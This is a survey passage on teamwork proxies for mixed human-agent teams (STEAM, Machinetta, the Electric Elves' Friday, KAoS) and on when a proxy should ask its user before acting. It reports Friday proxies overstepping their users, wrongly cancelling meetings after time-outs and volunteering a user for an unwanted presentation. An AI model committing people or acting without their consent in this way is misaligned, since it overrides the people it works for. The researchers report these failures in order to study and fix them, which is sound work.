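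The proxies also made commitments and assigned tasks without considering whether the domain agents had other things to do. Pynadath and colleagues list this as a limitation, because an agent may have goals and preferences of its own. The limitation did little harm in the evacuation, where the route planner had no other work. But Tambe and colleagues were already building a second application, in which the same kind of proxy would coordinate the researchers' own meetings.

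## Machinetta: lighter proxies for larger teams of robots, agents and people

When the institute turned from evacuation to earthquake response, its researchers kept STEAM's model of teamwork and the idea of one proxy per member, but redesigned the proxy for teams that would be more mixed and, they hoped, much larger. A fire chief on such a team, unlike TEAMCORE's route planner, has other work to do and views about which tasks to take on.

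### What was wrong with the earlier proxies

One complaint concerned how the proxies filled roles. According to Scerri and colleagues, members of the earlier teams volunteered for a role and the first volunteer got it. This is quick, but if a dozen trucks could fight a fire, the job may go to one on the far side of the city because its proxy answered first.

The group then added auctions to get better assignments. But bidding in many auctions overloads the proxies and the network. If 400 members each bid on 200 roles, they send 80,000 bids before anyone starts work.

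Coordination systems that could reassign roles typically did so only after a member had failed completely. For example, a fire truck that finished early couldn't relieve a slower one, because the slower truck hadn't failed.

*A prototype infrastructure for distributed robot-agent-person teams* argues that earlier proxies took too much coordination away from team members. This objection matters most for people. A fire chief may know better than any program which crew to send. Scerri and colleagues give the example of a firefighter who can't fight a particular fire because of a limitation her proxy has no record of, so the proxy would send her anyway if it alone made the decision.

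The new proxies have no name in their 2002 report. By 2005, in *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination*, Xu, Scerri and colleagues were calling the design "the Machinetta proxy architecture" and citing the 2003 prototype paper as its source.

### The five components of a proxy

The new proxy is a small Java program that can run on a laptop or a hand-held computer. It has five components, and each hides some details from the others:

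| Component | What it does | What the other components don't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Exchanges messages with other proxies | Whether the link is wired or wireless; they see only its bandwidth and cost |
| Coordination | Handles team plans and roles, and decides what to tell other proxies | How it reaches its decisions |
| State | Holds the proxy's current information | How it stores that information |
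| Adjustable autonomy | Decides whether the proxy or its member makes a coordination decision | How it weighs that choice |
| Member interface | Passes messages between the proxy and its member | Whether the member is a robot, an agent or a person, and how to reach it |

The coordination component treats every member as an abstract entity with certain capabilities. The adjustable autonomy component takes into account how burdensome it is to contact the member and how likely the member is to respond, but not what form a response takes. Scerri and colleagues suggest that the interface might write directly into a robot's memory, or infer a person's answer from their emotional reaction, and the rest of the proxy would work the same way.

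Suppose a robot finds an injured person. The interface in the robot's proxy turns the robot's signal into a belief the proxy can store. Because the robot can't treat injuries, the coordination component looks for a team member who can, and the communication component sends out an offer of the task. If a paramedic's proxy receives the offer, its adjustable autonomy component determines whether to accept on the paramedic's behalf or ask the paramedic first. The proxies could use the same coordination code for the robot and the paramedic.

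Designers can also replace one method without rewriting the rest. For example, they can swap the coordination component's policy for sharing information. Whenever a proxy learns something new, it uses this policy to decide whether to send the information immediately or never. This rules out waiting to see whether a teammate finds out independently, which was the best policy in some of Pynadath and Tambe's helicopter examples, but it makes the decision much easier to calculate.

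The drawback is that a hidden detail may matter. A coordination component whose only information about a firefighter is that she is "capable of fighting fires" can't allow for the exception in her case. Scerri and colleagues say it is an open question how much information a proxy needs about its member and the situation. They started with as little as possible and planned to test whether more would help.

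### How a team plan is written

The proxies still run a team-oriented program, but its plans look different from TEAMCORE's. This is the 2002 plan for fighting a fire, redrawn as text:

```
FIGHT FIRE at X
    starts when:   there is a fire at X
    ends when:     the fire at X is out
    needs:         3 to 6 members capable of "fight fire"
```

    Step 1: Go to fire
        starts when:   no condition
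        ends when:     at fire X
        needs:         capable of "move"

    Step 2: Extinguish
        starts when:   at the fire
        ends when:     the fire at X is out
        needs:         capable of extinguishing fires

    The same member should perform both steps.
```

As in TEAMCORE, the programmer writes no coordination messages. The evacuation program assigned each plan to a particular team or role, but any three to six capable members can carry out the fire plan. Since X can be any location, the same description can serve for every fire in the city. This suits a disaster in which nobody knows beforehand how many fires there will be or which crews will be free.

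The range of three to six also fixes a weakness in STEAM's formulas, under which an attack was viable as long as one armed helicopter remained. Here the programmer can specify that two trucks aren't enough. But the example has an ending condition only for success, while in STEAM, designers also listed what would make a plan unachievable or irrelevant. A crew following this plan as written would have no instruction to stop if the building collapsed.

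By 2005, Xu and colleagues were describing a plan as a template with four parts: a goal, the conditions for starting, a set of roles and a reward. Their version of the fire plan starts when there is both a fire alarm and smoke at X, and earns the team a reward of 100 when the fire is out. It has three roles:

| Task | Ability required | Resources required |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the fire truck | Skilled at driving it | Fire truck |
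| Fight the fire | Fire-fighting training | Hose, water |
| Search for victims | None | Breathing equipment |

Listing the resources separately makes it possible to represent a trained driver who has no truck. The reward gives the team a common scale for comparing how useful it is to pass a role or a piece of information to different members. The plan still needs conditions for abandoning it, because the team receives the reward only on success.

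The two starting conditions create a problem that STEAM's pilots seldom had. One member may hear the alarm while another sees the smoke, so neither knows that the plan should start. In a large team, the two observations have to be brought together before the plan can start.

### Three layers of role assignment

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single auction or call for volunteers with three methods, which the proxies can use in turn.

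The team-oriented program first supplies a default assignment, which can be a particular member or a simple rule, such as choosing the closest capable member or the one who noticed that the plan was needed. For instance, a paramedic who finds an injured person gets the job of helping. This requires no negotiation, and Scerri and colleagues expect it to be enough most of the time in some settings.

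In the second layer, whoever has the role can try to pass it on. The robot did this when it offered an injured person to a paramedic and perhaps took over the paramedic's search. Neither had failed, which shows that proxies can exchange roles to improve an assignment that was already working. These exchanges involve only a few members, and the rest of the team can continue undisturbed.

Local exchanges work less well when several roles compete for the same people. The proxies can then transfer the *responsibility for assigning* a whole group of roles to one member, such as a command centre. Suppose paramedic A is 100 metres from the first patient and B is 120 metres away. The closest-member rule sends A. Rescuers then find a second patient, 110 metres from A but 400 from B. Since A is busy, B has to go, and the two paramedics travel 500 metres in total. A command centre that considered both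 patients together would send B to the first and A to the second, for a total of 230 metres. (These distances are invented.)

Two proxies could find that swap without help. With more paramedics, the best assignment may require three or more of them to change patients at once, and a series of two-way swaps can miss it if each swap has to improve the assignment.

If the command centre sends a paramedic who lacks the right equipment for a patient, that paramedic can swap with a colleague nearby. Scerri and colleagues argue that combining central assignment with local swaps reduces both the information the centre needs and the amount of local bargaining.

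This is a sensible answer to the faults they found in earlier proxies, but the 2002 report describes it as preliminary and gives no measurements of how well it worked. The scenarios at that stage had up to ten trucks driven by software agents and one human fire chief, who helped assign roles and prioritize the fires. They did not yet include the robots or the paramedics with hand-held computers. Even the default rule becomes harder to use as a team grows, because somebody has to know where all the capable members are to find the closest one.

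### Coordination tasks as roles

In the third layer, one member can hand the job of assigning roles to another. The 2003 prototype paper extended this to coordination in general by representing coordination tasks as explicit roles. "Find someone to extinguish the fire at X" becomes a role, just as extinguishing the fire is. The role specifies what its holder is responsible for but not how to do it, so a proxy can fill it by running an algorithm and a person by using their judgement.

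TEAMCORE had no equivalent. Its proxies followed STEAM's procedure for finding a substitute, which did not let people take part in the search even when they could have found a better one.

The next step was to put the coordination task into its own small program, which Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) call a *coordination agent* in *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*. Each coordination agent contains one piece of a coordination protocol and can move between proxies. Unlike the agents the proxies represent, it does not fly aircraft or drive trucks.

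Proxies could fill a vacant role roughly as follows. The proxy that starts the fire plan creates a coordination agent for each role. The agent for the driver role moves to a nearby proxy, which checks whether its member can drive a fire truck and is free to do so. If the member takes the role, the search ends. If not, the agent moves on to another proxy. Only one proxy has to consider the role at a time, whereas an auction involves the whole team.

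As with the first-volunteer method, the role may go to an adequate member before the search reaches a better one. Token passing, the later method for very large teams, reduces this problem by setting a high minimum capability for each role and gradually lowering it after refusals. It still doesn't guarantee the best assignment, but it avoids collecting bids from hundreds of members.

### How much of joint intentions survives

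In STEAM, every team member has to commit to each plan, so a team of 400 with fifty plans would need 20,000 broadcasts to request and confirm commitments. Under STEAM's rule for weighing messages, the proxies would skip some of these, but only where they had good reason to think that everyone was already committed. If each plan has four roles and only the members who fill them have to commit, the same exchange takes four messages per plan, or 200 in total.

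In *Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams*, Scerri, Xu and colleagues (2004) organise a team along these lines, into subteams that change as the work changes. The earlier systems also had subteams, but designers wrote the possible subteams into a hierarchy in advance.

Joint intentions theory can still apply inside each subteam. The crews at one fire must report to each other about it, but crews on the other side of the city don't need to hold any beliefs about that fire. Both groups share the larger goal of responding to the earthquake.

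Xu and colleagues' 2005 model keeps that top-level goal, for which they cite STEAM, but its definitions contain no joint persistent goal and no mutual belief. It partly replaces these with a rule that only one member at a time can hold a given role or resource, so the team doesn't have to agree on who has it. For example, two drones can't both take the same job, even if neither knows the other exists.

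Probabilities replace another part of the agreement. In *Challenges in Building Very Large Teams*, a December 2004 workshop talk, Scerri says earlier teams were small because their algorithms needed accurate models of the team and its tasks. The newer algorithms use estimates, so a proxy looking for someone to do a task, for example, can use the likely availability of members with the right capabilities without tracking what each of them is doing.

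Information also travels differently, because each member communicates directly with only a few *acquaintances*, who pass it on to theirs. Xu and colleagues arrange these links as a *small-world network*, in which a short chain of acquaintances connects any two members. The report of an alarm and the report of smoke can then reach the same member without either going to the whole team.

But news can also fail to arrive. Suppose a passing crew from another subteam sees that the burning building has collapsed. It has no joint commitment to the plan for that building, so under the theory it has no specific duty to report the collapse, though the shared top-level goal gives it a reason to. If it does report, the message stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has reached the crews inside. The larger team has only a good chance that the news reaches someone who can use it, rather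 than a commitment to mutual belief.

Because possession is exclusive, no other member can take a role if the proxy holding it crashes, and members elsewhere may have no record that the role existed. This would be a new form of the earlier problem with the crashed scout. Xu and colleagues don't describe any runs with crashed members or lost messages, so we can't estimate from their experiments how often it would happen.

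Starting plans is also harder without a common leader. Two members who both learn of the alarm and the smoke might each start the fire plan and together recruit twice as many crews as the fire needs. According to the 2004 paper on search munitions, existing algorithms for starting plans, sharing information and assigning roles failed in very large teams, and the group had to develop new ones.

The group that stayed at the University of Southern California kept more of the original theory. In the 2005 account by Tambe and colleagues, proxies still carry out team plans in the tradition of joint intentions, and they both apply that theory and weigh costs and benefits when deciding what to communicate. Separate optimisation methods can assign tasks. Tambe and colleagues concede that they don't yet understand well how to choose among the available algorithms, which is also a problem for a proxy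 with three layers of role assignment.

Joint commitment therefore holds best among the few members working on the same plan. That may be all a large team needs most of the time, since a fire crew gains little from knowing about every other fire. The exceptions are events that affect several subteams at once, such as a water main failing, when a fixed limit on how far information spreads could do the most harm.

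### Tests with up to 800 members

The proxies went from coordinating fire trucks to coordinating larger teams of weapons. A wide area search munition is a small aircraft that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys it by crashing into it. Scerri, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues used their proxies to coordinate 200 simulated munitions that found and destroyed ground targets in support of a manned aircraft.

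The paper on scaling teamwork reports teams at least ten times larger than any previously published, with the same proxies working in two domains. The size increase is consistent with earlier published results, since STEAM's largest helicopter team had 16 members and a team of 200 is about twelve times that size. In his workshop talk, Scerri describes the increase as "several orders of magnitude", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

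Xu and colleagues tested teams of up to 800 members, but in an abstract simulator called TeamSim, so their results concern the coordination method more than the Java proxies. In the main experiment, 400 simulated drones searched a hostile area, each with an average of four acquaintances. The drones picked up 200 pieces of information and could carry out fifty plans, each with four starting conditions and four roles. Each of the fifty regions of airspace could hold at most three drones at once. Every completed plan earned 10 points, so the maximum score was 500.

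Xu and colleagues compared drones that passed roles, resources and information to random acquaintances with drones that chose recipients based on what they had previously received. For instance, a drone that has received a role from an acquaintance can infer that passing similar roles to that acquaintance is unlikely to reach a drone that will accept them. Over 100 trials, drones that learned from all three kinds of item earned almost twice the reward of those that chose recipients at random. They also needed substantially fewer messages to reach the same reward.

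In the last experiment, the team size ranged from 200 to 800 and the target was either 200 or 400 points. In both cases, the number of messages per drone stayed roughly constant as the team grew, and a team of 800 using the full method sent fewer messages per drone than a team of 200 passing items at random.

That is encouraging for each member, whose workload doesn't grow with the team. But the other conditions were unchanged, so the larger teams had the same fifty plans to carry out. If messages per drone stay constant, a team of 800 sends about four times as many in total as a team of 200 to do the same work. The comparison with random passing is also a weak test. It shows that learning where to send things helps, but not whether the method beats an auction, a central dispatcher or STEAM at team sizes where those can still run.

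Scerri listed two obstacles to using such teams in the real world. Designers needed better languages for writing team plans, and ways to predict how a team would perform in a new domain. The munitions project's Air Force sponsors had envisaged a few human operators controlling hundreds or even thousands of the weapons. The Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment* page now lists that project as no longer active, though someone may still use Machinetta elsewhere.

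## The human operator as one more team member

Unlike the simulated drones in the largest tests, a person may be busy, unwilling to do a task or in charge of the whole mission. Proxy systems have placed the human operator in one of three positions: outside the team, behind an interface program; inside the team, with a proxy that bids for jobs; or inside the team, with the same kind of proxy that a fire truck has.

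### The evacuation commander

In TEAMCORE's evacuation rehearsal, the human commander reached the team only through QuickSet. All eleven proxies that Tambe and colleagues describe belonged to software agents, so none represented the commander.

The proxies therefore had no information about the commander. QuickSet's proxy had a record that QuickSet could supply orders, so it sent its requests to QuickSet. If the commander had left the room, the team could not have distinguished this from a slow program. The team could ask the commander only for the mission's details, and the published parts of the team plan contain no step for approving a route or calling off a landing. The battalion commander in the earlier helicopter exercises could at least reject the company's plan.

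This arrangement doesn't treat the commander as sharing the team's commitment. But under joint intentions theory, members only have to report to each other, so no proxy has to tell the commander that the evacuation has failed. The programmers have to add that requirement separately.

### Friday and its user

The Electric Elves brought people into the team. Each researcher had a proxy called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations, ordered lunch and posted the user's whereabouts on a web page. The meetings were the team plans. If one Friday determined that its user would be late, it notified the other Fridays, which notified their users.

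Friday could read its user's calendar and check whether their workstation was idle. Some users carried a hand-held computer with a GPS receiver, which gave Friday their location. Friday could also look up how many people were due at a meeting and who was the most senior, and it learned some preferences from the user's earlier answers. It still often could not determine where the user was or what they intended. For example, an idle workstation did not show whether its user was walking to the meeting or had forgotten about it.

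When the weekly research meeting needed a presenter, the Fridays held an auction:

1. STEAM's rules require the team to make somebody responsible for an empty role, so the auction opens.
2. Each Friday can bid for its user, and its bid can state separately whether the user is capable of presenting and whether they are willing.
3. Bids may arrive over several days, and some users never bid.
4. An auctioneer agent or the human team leader closes the auction and assigns the role.

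In one auction, Jay Modi's Friday bid that Modi was able but unwilling to give the presentation. Paul Scerri's Friday made the highest bid, and Scerri got the job.

Friday could ask its user whether they would make a meeting or take on an open role, and what they wanted for lunch. Users could overrule Friday by watching an auction on screen and intervening. The team leader could also choose the presenter, which was useful because a series of individually sensible bids might give the same person the job every week. After the system went into daily use, the developers let users set constraints that forbade or required certain actions. A user who had set no constraint and wasn't watching the auction could still find out about a bid too late.

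### The fire chief

In the early Machinetta test bed, the fire chief belongs to the same team as the trucks and coordinates through the same kind of proxy. Scerri and colleagues gave the chief's proxy only a few abstract facts about the chief, such as abilities and the likelihood of a reply. A person's preferences affect the outcome mainly when the proxy refers a decision to that person, whereas Friday tried to learn its user's preferences in advance.

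The fire chief helps assign trucks to fires and decides which fires matter most. The designers call people a "special case" because people solve problems better than the software but get tired, forget things and miss messages. The chief's screen therefore shows fires and trucks on a city map and leaves out much of the detail.

When the proxy lets a person decide whether to take a role, that person may depart from the team's usual coordination for reasons nobody programmed. Scerri and colleagues suspect that people won't be comfortable in these teams without a lot of this freedom, though they don't test this in their initial report. The person has this freedom only over decisions that the proxy passes on. If the proxy has already accepted a role, the person has to undo that commitment instead of refusing the role.

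### What people want to be told

Tambe and colleagues built TEAMCORE's adaptive features on the premise that people differ in how much they want to know about the team's coordination, what they will give up to learn it, and which decisions they will let software make. They don't measure how much users differ, but the premise is hard to doubt, and their data suggest that even one person can vary. When they asked users whether Friday could act alone, some of the answers about meetings of moderate importance looked inconsistent. Either the users were inconsistent, or the eleven facts that Friday recorded about each meeting left out whatever explained the different answers.

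The evacuation proxies had sent their agents every message that the team plans called for, regardless of cost. That rule did not suit people, because wireless messages cost money in 2000 and some users preferred not to hear about a short delay. Friday could put a message on the user's screen, send it to their hand-held computer, or ask a third person to tell them face to face. A message on the screen cost almost nothing, but a user who had gone out would not see it. Asking a third person was reliable but took up that person's time.

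Friday always tried the screen first. If the user didn't acknowledge the message, it considered the other channels:

```
P(message arrives within time t) = 1 − e^(−λt)
        where λ is the channel's reliability

use another channel if
        (increase in the chance of reaching the user)
      × (value of the message)   >   cost of the channel
```

In an invented example, suppose that using the hand-held computer raises the chance of reaching the user in time from 0.2 to 0.7 and costs 1. This is justified for a message worth 4, where the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2, but not for a message worth 1, where the gain is only 0.5. Friday adjusted its estimates of cost and reliability using feedback from users about whether a channel had been appropriate and fast enough. In a preliminary test with hypothetical messages, most of the estimates stabilized, but Tambe and colleagues found it difficult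 to judge whether the resulting values were right.

This is considerate to the user, but it means the proxies can hold a mutual belief that the people they represent lack. If a meeting moves by ten minutes and one user prefers not to hear about small delays, all the Fridays may agree on the new time while that user turns up at the old one.

### Who is committed when a proxy accepts a role

The same gap matters more when a proxy makes a promise. Tambe's Friday once volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give, because it had over-generalised from a few examples. Suppose that the other Fridays accept such an offer before the user hears of it. Let f₁ be the volunteer's proxy, f₂ another member's proxy, u₁ the volunteer, and p the event that u₁ gives the presentation. Levesque and colleagues' theorem about individual goals then gives:

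```
JPG(f₁, f₂, p, q)   implies           PGOAL(f₁, p, q) ∧ PGOAL(f₂, p, q)

                    does not imply    GOAL(u₁, ◇p)
```

The proxies, not the user, hold the joint commitment. The theory guarantees that f₁ will pursue p and report if p is over, but not that anyone will give the presentation. It doesn't require a user with flu to report it, because the user never agreed to speak, so Friday has to find out on its own before it can tell the team.

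The formal description of the Electric Elves fits this reading. When a user has a meeting, Friday's role is to *ensure that its user arrives* at the scheduled time, even though Friday can only send messages, ask questions and change the schedule. The user, who has to get to the meeting room, isn't a party to the commitment.

One remedy is for Friday to ask the user before it accepts. The user then actually has the goal, but Friday has to interrupt them, which it was supposed to avoid. Another is to write the user's consent into the escape clause, so that q becomes "u₁ is willing". If Friday later discovers that u₁ isn't willing, the duty that Smith and Cohen added to the theory requires it to tell the others. They can then reopen the auction, but it may be too late to find a speaker who can prepare.

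A user might also give permission in advance, for example by letting Friday accept any presentation on certain topics. A person can be bound by what their representative signs, but joint intentions theory has no obvious place for commitments made this way. It defines commitment by what a member believes and wants, and a user who hasn't heard about the presentation has no beliefs about it. Theories that base the duty to teammates on agreements and obligations seem better suited to such cases.

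*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) also treats plans as a form of joint commitment, but it warns that people and software may interpret a recorded goal in incompatible ways, and that the record may go out of date. For example, a user may agree to "lead a discussion" and expect to chat for ten minutes when the team expects a prepared lecture.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people may coordinate effectively with language models by understanding accurately what the models can and can't do, even though the models lack "mutual intentionality". By the same reasoning, a researcher who knows Friday's habits might work well with it without a shared commitment as the theory defines it. But this depends on the researcher knowing what Friday has done.

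### The case against interchangeable roles

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich, Matthew Johnson and colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition object to designing mixed teams mainly by deciding who does what. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) distinguish two senses of autonomy, a machine's ability to do a task without help and its freedom to act without someone else's control. They argue that adjustable autonomy varies only the second, so it moves control between person and machine but gives little guidance on how they should help each other while they work.

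They draw on what Christofferson and Woods call the "substitution myth", the mistaken idea that a machine can take over a human activity without otherwise changing how the system works. When a robot takes over a search from a paramedic, someone has the new job of keeping track of what the robot has covered and noticing when it gets stuck.

Johnson and colleagues want designers to start from how the members' activities depend on each other. A *hard* dependency means one activity can't proceed without something, as when a room has only one door. A *soft* dependency means something would help but isn't necessary, such as hearing that a colleague is running late. The two sides also need matching abilities. If a person is to help a robot steer, the robot's navigation software has to accept outside guidance.

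STEAM's formulas can express that one role requires another, but not that it would be done better with the other's help. A proxy's list of required abilities can also make two very different members look equivalent. A robot and a paramedic may both be able to search a room, but the paramedic may also smell gas or change course after hearing a shout from the next room.

The criticism isn't entirely fair. One of Friday's main tasks was telling people that a colleague would be late, which Johnson and colleagues themselves give as an example of a soft dependency. The criticism applies better to help *within* a role. By design, the team plans don't specify how each member performs its role, so they don't provide for a person who guides a robot through one awkward doorway and then leaves it to continue.

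The early evidence for coactive design is thin. In a pilot study, twelve people in teams of two to eight searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Typically about 60 per cent of their communication was updates on their progress or on what they had seen. Much of this wasn't strictly necessary for the task, which supports the claim that soft dependencies matter, though the teams included no machines.

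Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, then paired each of 24 students with a software agent in the same game. Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, they directed each of the agent's actions, for example by telling it to go to a room. At the next, they could combine several actions in one command. At the third, they told it to find or deliver a colour, and at the highest, they gave it a single command to achieve the whole goal. The agent made no mistakes, but it reported only when it had finished a task.

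| Measure | Result as autonomy increased |
|---|---|
| Students' ranking of how demanding the agent was | Fell significantly |
| Students' ranking of how hard it was to follow what the agent was doing | Rose significantly |
| Time to complete the task | No significant difference (p = 0.20) |
| Blocks lost, ten in all | Five at the highest level, three at the lowest |
| Agent blocking the student from a room | Most frequent at the highest level |

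The highest level wasn't the fastest for 83 per cent of the students, but with four levels, chance alone would produce 75 per cent. The experiment gives good evidence that an independent but uncommunicative partner is hard to follow, and weaker evidence that the team gets less done. It can't show that coactive design solves the problem, because it has no version in which the agent shares what it sees. TEAMCORE's and Machinetta's proxies are supposed to share such information, so the result applies to them mainly when they decide a message isn't worth sending.

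Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, add that most work on allocating tasks considers only whether members are capable. They want designers also to consider willingness and outside factors, such as whether a machine has permission to make an ethical decision. Willingness depends on the role as well as the person. Somebody may be happy to carry a light box alone and reluctant to carry it with a robot, but glad of the robot's help with a heavy one. Friday's bids had separated capability from willingness more than twenty years earlier, but the Machinetta plan for fighting a fire lists only capabilities. Experts in two paired interviews and a five-person focus group thought the method had potential, but their opinions don't show whether teams designed with it perform better.

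### The designers' reply

The proxy designers had an answer before coactive design appeared. Scerri and colleagues describe the proxies as a homogeneous coordination layer "above" very different members. The layer is uniform because every member has the same obligations to the team, however much the members differ. A proxy may do nearly all of the coordination for a robot and leave much more of it to a person.

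Proxies can give people and machines a common set of duties without treating them as interchangeable. A truck can't take the chief's role unless it has the required abilities, and two members who can both fill a role may perform it differently. The common duties also let designers add a new kind of member without rewriting how everyone else coordinates.

But the problem that Johnson and colleagues describe then moves to the link between each proxy and its member. The proxies may coordinate perfectly while the fire chief can't tell what they are doing or why. Scerri and colleagues recognise this and say the interface needs careful design, but the uniform layer doesn't supply that design.

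It also has no built-in concept of rank. The later Machinetta proxies can represent part of a chief's job as a role, such as "assign crews to these fires". If the chief doesn't respond, another capable member could take it. This is sensible for assigning crews, but most organisations wouldn't let the authority to order people into a burning building pass to whichever member was free.

### A team with a chain of command

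Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson's institute built KAoS, a system that puts authority into the rules. By 2008, the group had tried it with a team of two people and five robots that had to catch an intruder on a cluttered pier. One person, the "Commander", worked out of sight of the pier and used speech and a graphical display. The other, the "Lieutenant", worked beside the robots with a laptop in a backpack and a head-mounted display.

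KAoS regulates the robots through *policies*, which permit, forbid or require actions. Designers and operators can change them during a mission without changing the robots' own software. These are some of the policies in plain words:

```
A robot must tell whoever requested an action when that action
    has been completed, has been aborted or has failed.
A robot may carry out requests from its team leader.
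A robot may accept requests from higher up the chain of command,
    but must then notify its team leader.
A robot may not carry out requests from just anyone.
```

The Commander formed two subteams to block the two ways off the pier. One had two robots, with a robot as leader, and the other had two robots led by the Lieutenant. The Commander asked by voice to be told when each team was in position, and KAoS turned this request into a new obligation for the team leaders. The teams then searched the pier, and a robot found the intruder.

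The Lieutenant tried to use the fifth robot for the capture, but it belonged to neither subteam, and KAoS blocked the order. The Lieutenant had to ask the Commander, who reassigned the robot, and the team caught the intruder. A Machinetta proxy could have offered the job directly to any capable robot that was free. That would probably have been quicker, but it would have let a member take a robot that the Commander might have been holding for something else.

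The first policy closely resembles STEAM's duty to report, and the group built on Tambe's work and joint intentions theory. STEAM members must report to everyone who shares the goal, whereas a KAoS robot must report to the person or robot that made the request, and sometimes to its leader. The policies above do not require the two people to report anything. Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues, in *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*, require robots to respond to authorised people whenever necessary, whether the person wants to steer by remote control, give detailed instructions or set a general goal.

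The critics of interchangeable roles accepted people as team members but rejected the idea that membership gives everyone the same authority and duties. The Lieutenant joined a subteam just as the robots did, and one robot led another. The pier exercise shows that working robots can follow rules that give members different authority and duties. But it covered only one scenario and had no rival team coordinated by proxies, so it can't show which approach catches more intruders.

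### Peers, supervisors and handlers

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) cite a 2004 classification of the roles machines can play in human teams: helping individuals with their own tasks, acting as an equal member, or supporting the team as a whole. Friday fits the first and third roles better than the second, because it never gave a presentation itself and its user was the member whose work counted.

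More recent work mostly allows for several kinds of membership. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) hold that any person and machine working towards a shared goal can form a team, as long as their activities depend on each other and the machine can act with some independence. Members usually have explicit roles, such as supervisor, performer or supporter. On this view, an operator can belong to the team and still be in charge of it, which removes much of the dispute over the word "member".

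The practical criticism from coactive design still stands, however. According to Verhagen and colleagues, machines lack the knowledge, skills and strategies to manage their interdependence with people effectively. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) finds that in many current collaborations, agents built on language models respond to instructions rather than acting as equal partners who actively work out what people intend. Better language skills have made machines easier to instruct, but a person giving instructions is closer to the evacuation commander's position than to the fire chief's.

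Some researchers think that equality between humans and AI is the wrong aim where lives are at stake. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that soldiers should work with AI systems as handlers work with military dogs. Handler and dog train together and build trust, but the handler gives the orders and bears the responsibility. The paper acknowledges a risk in the analogy, since handlers may become attached to a system and value its survival too highly.

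People already seem to assign responsibility in roughly this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about morally serious mistakes where it was unclear how two teammates shared responsibility. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. These judgements about imagined cases don't settle who *ought* to be responsible, but they suggest that colleagues may well blame the user if a proxy accepts a job without the user's knowledge and nobody does it.

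The two designs can be combined, either by building a chain of command into a uniform layer of proxies or by using proxies for routine messages in a team that already has one. They conflict over whether the team should wait or a proxy should decide when the person in charge doesn't respond. There is little evidence on which works better in large mixed teams because, as Verhagen and colleagues note, researchers have done little work on teams with several people and several machines.

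## When a proxy should ask its user: transfer-of-control strategies

In the Electric Elves, each researcher had a proxy called Friday, which often got no answer when it asked its user a question. Waiting for a reply could leave colleagues sitting in a meeting room with no news, but acting without one could cancel the wrong meeting. The designers' first method handled this problem badly, and their work on a second produced a general theory of when a proxy should ask, act or arrange for more time.

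### Two decision trees and a timer

The first Fridays learned from their users' answers. In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) gave each proxy two decision trees, sets of branching questions that a program builds from past examples. One tree predicted what the user would want to do when they were going to miss a meeting or arrive late, such as delaying it by five minutes or cancelling it. The other predicted whether the user would let Friday do this without asking. During training, Friday suggested an action, and the user ticked a box to say whether it should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

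Five people tried the system for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of the more experienced ones. User 1's proxy made no more errors after the first ten of 20 meetings, and User 1 let it act alone. User 2 tended to choose something different each time, so User 2's proxy kept making errors over ten meetings, and User 2 kept full control. The trial tested whether a proxy could learn its user's choices, but not what happens to everyone else when a user who has kept control fails to reply.

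A Friday proxy that had learned to ask its user soon ran into this problem. It would wait indefinitely for a reply while the other attendees gathered and waited for a message that never came, as the helicopter pilots had at the holding point. The designers added a five-minute time limit, after which the proxy took the action its first tree suggested.

In continuous use, this version led to what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures". Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday timed out and wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Friday had also timed out before it volunteered Tambe for the unwanted presentation.

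After five minutes of silence, the timer returned the decision to Friday, which was worse at making it than its user. Friday had asked because its user didn't trust it with that kind of decision, and waiting didn't make it any better at deciding. The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other attendees, or for the fact that one long delay would have been better than dozens of short ones.

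Scerri and colleagues accept that the trees might eventually have learned to handle all this, but only with a very large amount of training data. Collecting that data in an office would have meant wrongly cancelling some meetings.

### Strategies instead of a single choice

Scerri and colleagues define the problem by six things, shown here for a meeting:

| Part of the problem | In the meeting example |
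|---|---|
| Agent | Friday |
| Joint activity | The meeting |
| Agent's role | Ensure that the user arrives at the scheduled time |
| Coordination constraints | Everyone attends at the same time |
| Decision | Will the user be there at that time? |
| Possible deciders | The user or Friday |

The deciders don't have to belong to the team. The agent has no guarantee of when a decider will answer or how good the answer will be. If it asks by email, it may be unable to detect whether the user has read the question.

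The agent can do two kinds of things. It can transfer control of the decision to any of the deciders, including itself, or it can change the constraints, for example by postponing the meeting. A *transfer-of-control strategy* is a planned sequence of these actions, which the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. With H for asking the human, A for the agent acting by itself and D for delaying the team's activity, some strategies are:

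```
A          decide without asking
H          ask, and wait as long as it takes
H(5)A      ask, wait up to 5 minutes, then decide
H(10)DHA   ask, wait up to 10 minutes, delay the activity,
           ask again, then decide
ADAH       try to decide; if that takes too long, delay and try
           again; finally hand the decision to the human
```

The first version of Friday used H whenever it had learned to ask, and the version with the timer used H(5)A. The last strategy is for an agent that can't always decide promptly, perhaps because its computer is running more urgent tasks.

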